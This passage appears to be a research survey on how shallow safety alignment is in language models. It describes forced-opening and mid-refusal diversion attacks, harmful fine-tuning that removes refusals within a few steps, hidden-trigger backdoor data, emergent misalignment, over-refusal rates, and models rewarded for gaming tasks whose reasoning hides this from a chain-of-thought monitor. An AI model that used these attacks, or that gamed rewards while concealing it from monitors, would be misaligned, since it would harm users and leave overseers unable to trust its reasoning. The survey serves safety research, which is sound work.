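Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked how often a smaller model would have chosen a different next token. When the smaller model was not a reasoning model, this rate dropped to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait" and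 "perhaps".

The smaller models' size does not seem to explain the gap, because a reasoning model that also had 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base did decrease as the response went on, as Lin and colleagues had found. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore seems to describe instruction tuning better than it describes training for reasoning.

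*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used a symmetric relative of the KL divergence to measure how much the base and trained models' predictions differed at each token of the trained models' own solutions to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and 98% for the other. On average it was highest at the start of a solution and rose a little again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions varied a lot, with isolated peaks anywhere in the text.

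The team also tested whether the peaks mattered by swapping tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of base-model choices into the trained model's solutions erased its advantage. So a few positions accounted for most of the improvement, and they were not all at the beginning.

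Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave higher divergence throughout the response, though it was still highest near the start. Supervised training can evidently change late tokens when the targets are mathematical solutions. Refusals may differ because they are more predictable.

Safety training of reasoning models can also reward text well past the opening. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that requires the reasoning to include a safety assessment and scores whether the reasoning and the answer are harmless and agree with each other, so much of the text can affect the score. Before that stage, supervised training teaches the model a fixed pattern of assessing, justifying, refusing and redirecting. A comparison with the original model would therefore reflect this new format as well as any change in safety.

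In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 500 of its own replies to harmful requests. The copies had the same weights, but one had an extra instruction to be safe. The divergence between them peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth.

A safety instruction applies no gradient to any token, yet it produces a profile with the same shape as safety training does. The early peaks in this section's profiles may therefore arise partly because a model continues whatever reply it has begun, so they do not prove on their own that the training signal failed to reach later tokens.

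### What the size of a difference leaves out

A small divergence at each token can add up to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, a base model has a 0.1% chance of switching to a refusal and the aligned model has a 2% chance, and that their predictions otherwise agree. The KL divergence at each token is only about 0.04, which would be barely visible on a graph that starts near 2. Over 100 tokens, the base model switches in about 10% of replies and the aligned model in about 87%.

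That doesn't seem to have happened in the models Qi and colleagues studied, which often failed to recover from forced openings, but it took a behavioural test to find this out.

A large divergence can also be irrelevant to safety. If a base model prefers "help" to "assist" by nine to one and the aligned model prefers "assist" by the same ratio, the divergence at that token is about 1.76. That is about as large as the early peak Bach and colleagues measured, but neither word is safer than the other.

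Real measurements include a lot of this stylistic difference. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model in training diverged from its safer teacher. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these positions and 48.3% of the total divergence. Over half of the divergence had no clear connection with safety, although safety-related tokens diverged on average more than twice as much as the others.

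Total KL divergence can be just as uninformative. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a reasoning model of the same size. The KL divergence was nearly the same on harmless prompts (345.7) and adversarial ones (345.1), so it doesn't show whether the reasoning model handles harmful requests differently.

On some tasks, a model's strongly preferred opening can have little effect on whether its answer is correct. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it gave 99.5% of its probability to a single first token, and Qwen3.6-27B gave 97.4%. Forcing these models to start with a far less likely token changed the share of correct solutions by at most 6.3 percentage points. In the refusal-phrase experiment, by contrast, a few words removed nearly all the harm. Measuring how much an opening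 matters therefore requires changing it, because the probabilities alone don't show its effect.

KL divergence is also never negative, so it can't show whether training made a token more or less likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead used the signed change in each token's log-probability to choose which of the base model's tokens to replace. This recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements than choosing by divergence or uncertainty.

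In work on safety, two lists of affected tokens look very different, perhaps because they differ in which model favours the tokens. Bach and colleagues listed tokens that the base model favours, and found mostly punctuation and formatting. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) used discrepancies to identify the tokens most tied to safety in three aligned Llama and Gemma models, and found mostly pieces of stock refusals, such as "I", "cannot", "fulfill" and "request".

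The choice of text can change the result as much as the choice of measure. Low divergence is reassuring when measured on a model's own refusals but worrying when measured on another model's harmful answers, so researchers who publish a divergence profile should always state who wrote the text. None of the newer studies repeats the comparison by Qi and colleagues on a model released in 2026.

### Where refusal happens inside the network

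Output probabilities don't show how a network arrives at a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, then looked inside the trained models. The first method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

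The table shows how the resulting models behaved. Attack success is the share of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts that got past the model's defences, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that it refused.

| Training | Attack success: Llama / Gemma / Qwen | Over-refusal: Llama / Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 59.1% / 51.2% | 6.0% / 0.4% / 17.2% |
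| Supervised | 47.8% / 44.2% / 35.3% | 59.6% / 36.0% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 38.6% / 36.6% | 42.8% / 0.8% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 3.4% / 18.8% | 34.4% / 31.6% / 32.0% |

ORPO resisted attacks best but refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Its advantage may come partly from its training data. Because ORPO needs pairs of replies, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the supervised methods had 20,000, most of them harmless.

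To study the internal computation, they used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At each layer, they subtracted the model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that separates the two kinds of prompt. In all three models, the directions from supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, supervised training and ORPO produced a signal that peaked in the middle layers, while training with reasoning produced one that built up gradually through the network.

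Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the activity of individual components to see which ones affected refusal. The results depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama after supervised training, a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. In Qwen, attention heads mattered little under any method, and most of the effect came from the blocks that process each token separately.

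In Llama after supervised training, strongly pushing the model's activity along its refusal direction cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 35.5% to zero, while accuracy in Gemma stayed fairly stable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods produces refusals that are spread over many components, separable from general ability and correctable with small edits. The finer details deserve some caution because 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

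These results concern depth in layers, not depth in tokens. Every token passes through every layer, so a model could spread its refusal computation across the whole network and still determine at the first word whether it will refuse. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure token positions, but they have released their nine models. Running them all on the same harmful answers would show whether training with reasoning also makes refusal extend further into a reply.

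## Evidence that training changes behaviour outside the part it was applied to

Fine-tuning can change behaviour it was not directly applied to. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes give harmful replies to questions that have nothing to do with code. Reasoning models rewarded only for their final answers also change how they reason, though not always in a useful way.

### How a local update travels

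Suppose training takes one small gradient step, of size η, to make token a more likely. The log-probability of another token b, in a context that never appeared in training, then changes by roughly

change in log P(b) ≈ η × ∇ log P(a) · ∇ log P(b)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. When a and b share weights, the sum is usually not zero, and its sign determines whether b becomes more or less likely. If they depended on separate weights, the sum would be zero and b would not change.

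An update can also change what a later step receives. In the two-step example, training the model not to start complying meant it rarely reached the second step.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer also changes the reasoning that precedes it. The usual algorithms apply one score to every token in the reply, so the reasoning tokens get a gradient too, and reasoning that tends to lead to high-scoring answers becomes more likely.

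A trait that no reward targets can spread in the same way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly a reply shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that reply's probability. If each reply's own s is fixed, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

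For example, suppose half of a model's replies are correct, and an update multiplies the probability of correct replies by 1.2 and of incorrect ones by 0.8. If 20% of replies agree with the user's guess and four-fifths of those are correct, the share that agree rises to 22.4%, even though the reward doesn't depend on agreement.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The covariance closely matched the measured change in how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model. However, the equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, whatever the cause, and calculating ω requires the model from after the update. The match therefore shows that the estimates are accurate, but it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers caused the change. Soubki and colleagues propose that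 the same process causes harmful behaviour to spread, but they don't test this.

### Reasoning when only the answer earns reward

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open reasoning models with faulty rewards based only on the final output. They also trained a control version of each model with a reward that matched the instructions. The table shows how often the outputs satisfied the faulty reward at the expense of the real task, averaged over the three models.

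| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Control models | Models with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two equally good replies | Preferring the one from Gemini | 0% | 98% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% |

The reasoning gave little sign of this. On the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the limit after reasoning mostly about how to stay within it. A monitor, a second language model that saw the task and the reasoning but not the output, flagged only 18% of the offending replies on average.

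The reasoning had still adapted to the reward, at least on two of the tasks. Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained models write outputs from the trained models' reasoning. On the word-limit task, the untrained models also tended to exceed the limit, because the reasoning listed many topics to cover. On the scoring task, the reasoning often ended with the biased scores, which the untrained models copied. So the reasoning led to the rewarded behaviour without stating the aim, as one would expect if training reinforced whatever reasoning led to reward.

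Shared weights may explain other changes. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which would not have helped much with writing the program. Yan and Hewitt cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) for the concern that reasoning may become harder to monitor simply because one model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. To separate the two routes, a trainer could apply the reward to the output tokens alone. Any remaining change in the reasoning would then come through the shared weights. Using separate networks for reasoning and output would close that route too. Yan and Hewitt's experiments do neither, so they don't show how much each route contributed.

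Their remedy keeps the faulty reward but changes which reasoning the model tries. Another language model studies a finished training run and describes what the reward seems to favour. Training then restarts with that description in the prompt for half of the sampled replies, and the model learns from those replies as if the description had not been there. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. Reward can reinforce candid reasoning only if some samples contain it, and ordinary training had produced few such samples. The remedy also caused false alarms on models trained with the correct reward, especially on the scoring task.

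Even a correct reward doesn't reliably improve the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with reward for correct answers. They cut each piece of reasoning short after k tokens, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer, p_k, with the probability after all T tokens, p_T. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average difference:

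importance = (1/T) × Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A value of zero means that the reasoning made no difference to the answer. They also measured sufficiency, the share of cases in which a separate model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it gave with the question in view.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better. On those tasks the reward depended little on which reasoning the model wrote, so training did nothing to keep the reasoning informative. Adding a reward for importance and sufficiency raised both, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training, which rewarded only the answers.

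In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a related result about the language in which models reason. They define drift as the KL divergence of a model's output distribution from that of human language. Supervised training keeps drift below a fixed limit, because a model whose fit to human-readable examples never worsens can't move arbitrarily far from them. Rewarding correct answers sets no such limit, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't lower the score. The theorem shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that gradient descent will produce it.

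Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift caps the achievable reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the highest-scoring model puts all its probability on one answer to each question, which makes the divergence infinite even if the reasoning stays readable. They acknowledge this, but argue that on problems too hard for people, a correct answer after human-like faulty reasoning would mean the words had changed meaning. Their experiments are more informative about what happens in practice. On tasks the base model could not already do, reward training caused more drift than supervised training. Separate runs from the same starting model also developed different habits of language.

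Spillover from reasoning to answers can be small. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS-20B for 50 steps to reason in a way that a monitor can follow. On a test of ethical judgment with a cue pointing towards one answer, the model's reasoning influenced its answer more often after training, but it chose the cued answer about as often as before.

### Emergent misalignment

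The results of the reasoning experiments combine the effects of shared weights with the effects of one part of a reply on another. Emergent misalignment experiments isolate the effects of shared weights, because the test questions start new conversations that contain none of the training text.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers, including praise for dictators, to some questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause the harm.

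Later work found the effect in many other models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items from the training domain. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good replies. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the replies matters, not just fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

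The effect is also fragile. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code produced misaligned answers at rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while the supposedly harmless educational version produced them at rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely as an artefact of differences in reply length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

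### What makes training spread

The best-tested predictor is how similar the model's internal state on a new question is to its internal states on the training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 822 questions from real chatbot conversations that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state on each question was from its average state on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer questions drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

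That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the best-performing layer of each network. Distance also did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to a question could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but the correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12.

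Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Because they changed the data directly, this is stronger evidence that resemblance matters than a correlation would be. However, a new format also changes other things, such as how easily the model learns from the examples.

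Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model can already represent. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and used the difference in the model's activity to find a small set of internal directions. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

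These are causal tests, but they cover only one model, and Li and colleagues dispute the general account. When they instructed models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. They also compared the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless behaviour in models fine-tuned on different datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

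The two sets of findings may be compatible. Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found close agreement among advice datasets. A shared character might therefore explain spread between similar datasets, but not every case. Repeating Nadaf's removal test on models trained with code and advice versions of the same content would help settle this.

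Stronger training usually causes more change outside the part it was applied to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment grew in most of their runs as the loss on the narrow training data fell. This fits the formula for a local update, in which the side effect grows with the size of the step. There is less evidence on weak pressure. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, and found no clear loss of monitorability. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage, though nobody has established how much is enough.

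Behaviour changes might also spread because a narrow solution is harder to learn than a broad one. "Give bad advice" may take a smaller change to the weights than "give bad advice only about money". Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution easier to reach and more stable. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, hoping that one would lead to a narrower solution. None produced a model that learned the training data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because the schedules did not reward narrowness.

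Nadaf's removal test points to the same conclusion, since it eliminated the bad advice in the training domain along with the broad misalignment. But Nadaf scored both on the same alignment scale, so anything that improved the model's behaviour in general would have reduced both.

### Spread in an unwanted direction

Fine-tuning can change untrained behaviour without improving it, and attempts to control these changes can make the behaviour worse. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a model's activity away from a bad-character direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push. Li and colleagues tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code. The medical model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas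 removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.3%.

Emergent misalignment is also a counterexample to Young's view that incidental changes don't matter for safety, because the model gives harmful answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

These results leave open whether safety training that teaches a model to refuse at the start of a reply also makes it more likely to stop partway through a harmful one. If training spreads more between similar internal states, this may depend on how closely the model's state partway through a harmful reply resembles its state when it begins a refusal. That is conjecture, since Li and colleagues compared whole questions rather than positions within a reply. Researchers could test it with the same method by measuring the distance between these two states at each position of a harmful reply before safety training, then checking whether training raises the chance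 of switching to a refusal most at the positions where the distance is smallest.

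## What happens when a reply leaves the trained opening

Divergence profiles give only indirect evidence about what an aligned model does once a harmful reply is under way. Researchers have tested this directly by supplying part of the reply and letting the model continue it, or by fine-tuning the model further until it picks a different opening by itself. In the small open models studied most, both methods bring back most of the harmful output that safety training had removed.

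### Forced openings

Qi and colleagues ran their forced-opening test with the same harmful answers they had used for their KL profile. As they supplied more of each answer, the attack success rate against the aligned 7B models rose from near zero to over 50%. The table gives the rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
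| 40 | 57.0% |

Five tokens produce almost three-quarters of the 40-token rate, and going from 20 to 40 tokens raises the rate by less than the variation between runs. This pattern is consistent with shallow alignment, in which safety training has little effect after the first few tokens of a reply.

The curve also levels off well below 100%. The model probably did recover in some of the remaining replies. Others may have been partly harmful, since the measure counts only replies that get the highest score. The base model's rate without a forced opening, 68.6%, is a fairer ceiling. By that rough standard, 40 supplied tokens cancel most of the benefit of safety training.

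The judge may have reacted to the supplied text rather than to what the model added, but this cannot account for much of the 57%. If it did, every model would score badly after a long harmful opening, and a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover scored only 4.5% with 40 tokens supplied.

A reply can also leave its usual opening by chance. Qi and colleagues sampled many replies to each HEx-PHI request under varied settings and counted the request as a failure if any reply was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 54.9% of the requests. The chance of harm in any single reply can be much smaller. If each of 50 independent replies had a 1.6% chance of being harmful, about 55% of requests would produce at least one harmful reply. In another test, an automated search altered the request to make a compliant opening more likely, and this attack succeeded 36.5% of the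 time.

### Diversion after a refusal has begun

A forced opening puts harmful text where the refusal would normally go. Lyu and colleagues instead let the reply begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in it, and had the model continue from there. On both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, more than 75% of the resulting replies were harmful. The rate generally rose with the length of the passage, but ten tokens could be enough to change a refusal into a harmful reply.

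They also compared the two positions directly, using a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on ordinary refusals and everyday instructions.

| Harmful tokens supplied | At the start of the reply | Partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The rates varied by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points between runs, so the two columns are effectively the same. Having already begun to refuse gave the model no measurable protection. (These rates are higher than those Qi and colleagues found for similar lengths, but the models had different training, so the comparison within each study is the safer one.)

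Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is an incomplete goal for safety training. Their result is consistent with the finding that training changes mainly the first few tokens. If a model's later predictions are close to those of its base model, it should follow whatever text came last, which is what happens. The result rules out the idea that a safe opening keeps the rest of the reply safe. It also suggests that counting tokens from the start is the wrong way to describe what a model has learned, because the kind of text the model has just read seems to matter more than how far into the reply it is. Even the models that Lyu and colleagues trained to recover from forced openings did worse when the harmful passage usually came later.

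The experiment is also evidence against placing Young's harm horizon at the end of a refusal phrase, because most of the diverted replies began with part of a refusal and still scored as harmful.

### Why a model continues text it did not write

More than one mechanism could produce autoregressive consistency. The simplest is ordinary next-token prediction, because most documents that begin an answer go on to finish it.

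Another possibility, specific to assistants, is that chat training separates the user's text from the model's own, and a model might learn to treat anything in its own turn as something it has decided. It would then treat a supplied opening as a decision to comply. If that were the main cause, forced-opening rates would measure how firmly a model sticks to its apparent decisions, and would be weaker evidence of whether safety training had affected the later tokens.

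The evidence leans towards plain continuation. Base models show the same pattern in reverse: they mostly stay harmless after a refusal phrase, even though no chat training has taught them which turn is theirs. The diversion results also support this explanation. In those cases, the model's own turn contains a decision to refuse followed by a decision to comply. If authorship mattered, the earlier refusal should pull the reply back at least a little, but it had no visible effect. The model could also treat the turn as a change of mind, though, so this isn't conclusive. A cleaner test would present the same harmful passage once in the model's turn and once as a quotation from somebody else, and ask for a continuation each time. A large difference between the continuations would show that apparent authorship matters.

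Newer models can sometimes tell that the text isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave models questions with two possible answers, kept those on which a model's preference was consistent, and then supplied text that favoured the other answer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the set-up, and never flagged its own text. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong.

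A low attack success rate in forced-opening tests could overstate how well a model recovers from a harmful opening. A model that rejects the forced opening because it recognises the style as foreign might still continue a harmful reply that it began in its own style, for instance after sampling an unlikely first token.

The problem may be smaller than it seems. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Returning because the content is objectionable is close to how a safe model should behave, and a model might also do this when it started the reply itself. Researchers could test this by collecting the rare harmful openings a model produces unprompted and using them in place of another model's text.

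Recognition can't explain the high rates in the 7B models, since it would have pushed those rates down.

### How quickly later fine-tuning undoes a refusal

Fine-tuning can move a reply off its trained opening without any supplied text. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, with most of the rise between the second step (22.4%) and the fourth (76.4%). Many more passes through the data raised the rate only to 88.9%.

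The two-step example shows why so little training could be enough. If only the aligned model's probability of starting rises, from 0.01 to 0.925, the total harm becomes 0.925 × 0.95, or about 0.88. The second step doesn't have to change, because safety training never removed the ability to finish. The real model may not work exactly like this, but six training steps are too few to teach a 7B model much new about the subjects of the harmful answers.

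Fine-tuning on harmless data can do some of the same damage. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of conversations with short summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 23.4%. The rate was 15.4% when the model was trained instead to write database queries, and 3.3% when it was trained on school mathematics problems. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and rose only to between 2.0% and 2.9% on the same three datasets, so this kind of damage depends heavily on the model.

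Qi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch at the start of the reply. Chat training had made Llama assign very high probability to a few friendly opening phrases, but the summaries and queries start with the answer. This mismatch produced large gradients on the first few tokens. The resulting updates might also have disturbed the model's refusals, which depend on the same positions and weights.

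They offer this as a hypothesis, and the timing supports it. In one run on the summaries, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and was only 25.5% after more than 600. The strongest support comes from learning-rate warm-up, a standard practice of starting with very small steps and building up to the full size. Warming up over the first ten steps cut the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%. Most of the damage evidently came from taking large steps before the model had adjusted to the new format, rather than from the summaries themselves.

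### Holding the first five tokens in place

If refusal depends mainly on the opening, then keeping the opening fixed should preserve refusal even while the rest of the model's behaviour changes. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that restrains each position separately. For the target token at position t, let R_t be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original aligned model. The loss for one example is

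loss = Σ_t (2 / β_t) × log(1 + R_t^(−β_t))

where β_t sets the strength of the restraint at that position. The gradient for each token is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + R_t^β_t)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so R_t is 1, every weight is 1, and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the target becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, R_t grows and the weight shrinks, much faster when β_t is large. The table shows the three values of β_t that Qi and colleagues used and how much each reduces the weight.

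| Position in the reply | β_t | Weight when the target is 10 times likelier | Weight when it is 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Sixth onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Training goes ahead almost as usual from the sixth token on. It nearly stops on the second to fifth tokens once a target has become ten times more likely. The restraint on the first token is fairly mild, so "held in place" is slightly too strong there.

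The new loss restrains training only after the model has begun to change, so a large first step could cause damage before any token's weight in the loss has fallen. Qi and colleagues therefore combined the loss with warm-up. They also tested each alone, which is essential for interpreting the results. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The "obedient identity" examples teach the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. The hidden-trigger data contain harmful answers only for requests that include a particular phrase, and the rates shown for these data are for requests with that phrase.

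| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Restraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The reduction in harmful answers clearly depends on the restraint on the first tokens. The restraint alone removes about two-thirds of the harm, and combining it with warm-up removes nearly all of it, while warm-up alone has no effect. On the summaries, warm-up accounts for nearly all of the drop from 23.4% to 3.2%. Warm-up alone lowers the rate to 3.8%, while the restraint alone leaves it at 23.1%. The summary result therefore supports the account of oversized early steps but adds almost nothing to the case for the restraint.

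A second comparison, also using Llama-2-7B-Chat, varied where the restraint applied. The summary score measures overlap with reference summaries, and mathematics accuracy is the share of correct answers after training on school problems.

| Restraint | Attack success, harmful answers | Summary score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 51.7 | 41.7% |
| Weak everywhere (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
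| Medium everywhere (β = 0.5) | 7.2% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| Strong everywhere (β = 2) | 0.5% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
| Stronger on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

The cleanest evidence comes from the runs in the second and last rows, which used the same weak setting from the sixth token onwards and differed only in the first five. One had an attack success rate of 86.2% and the other 4.6%. A strong restraint on every token was even safer, but left mathematics accuracy far below the 25.5% that the model had before any fine-tuning.

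Concentrating the restraint on the first five tokens works better than applying a medium restraint at every position, though the medium restraint achieves a good part of the same benefit. On harmful answers, the medium restraint reached 7.2%, and its mathematics score was less than three points below that of the five-token version. The gap was wider on the other two harmful datasets, where the medium restraint reached 17.1% against 8.1% for the obedient identity and 24.3% against 10.9% for the hidden trigger.

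The five-token version kept most of the useful learning. The summary score was 25.5 before fine-tuning, so this version kept about 94% of the gain. It kept only about 73% of the gain on mathematics, although Gemma lost nothing there (63.6% against 63.3% for ordinary fine-tuning). It also reduced Gemma's attack success rate after training on harmful answers from 81.6% to 1.9%.

### What the experiment locates

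The experiment shows that when these models generate their own replies, harmful fine-tuning has to change little besides the opening. If the harm had come mainly from changes later in the reply, restraining the first five tokens would have made little difference.

It also provides some evidence about whether the effects of training spread through shared weights. Harmful targets from the sixth token onwards kept most of their optimization pressure, and each of those updates changed the same weights that produce the opening. Because the weight w_t is never negative, the loss has no term that lowers the probability of a harmful opening after other updates have raised it. Training on the later parts of harmful answers could therefore have made harmful openings more likely too, but in these runs it mostly didn't. This may be because the later targets carried little signal, since the aligned model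 already predicted them much better than the opening ones.

The restrained model may still be unsafe after its fifth token, because it has just trained on harmful continuations with hardly any restraint. In the two-step example, the procedure keeps the probability of starting a harmful reply low, but leaves the probability of finishing one at 0.95 or higher. A forced opening would therefore probably work at least as well on this model as on the original. Running a forced-opening test before and after the restrained training would show whether it does, and so whether the method preserves all of a model's safety or only the part that operates at the start.

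The defence also works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use its loss. A company that fine-tunes its own models on customers' data can impose that loss, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave it out.

### Who may write the start of a reply

Forced openings matter in practice only where a caller can write part of the model's turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control the program that picks the tokens. For a company-hosted model, it depends on the company's interface, and Anthropic has reversed its policy on this.

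In 2025, Anthropic offered prefilling as a feature. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, enforcing a format such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic ended support in early 2026 with Claude 4.6. ProAndMax, a developer who built a workaround, reported in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that the feature was removed without a deprecation period and that requests using it returned an error. For the current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also lists prefilling among the requests that return an error, and tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

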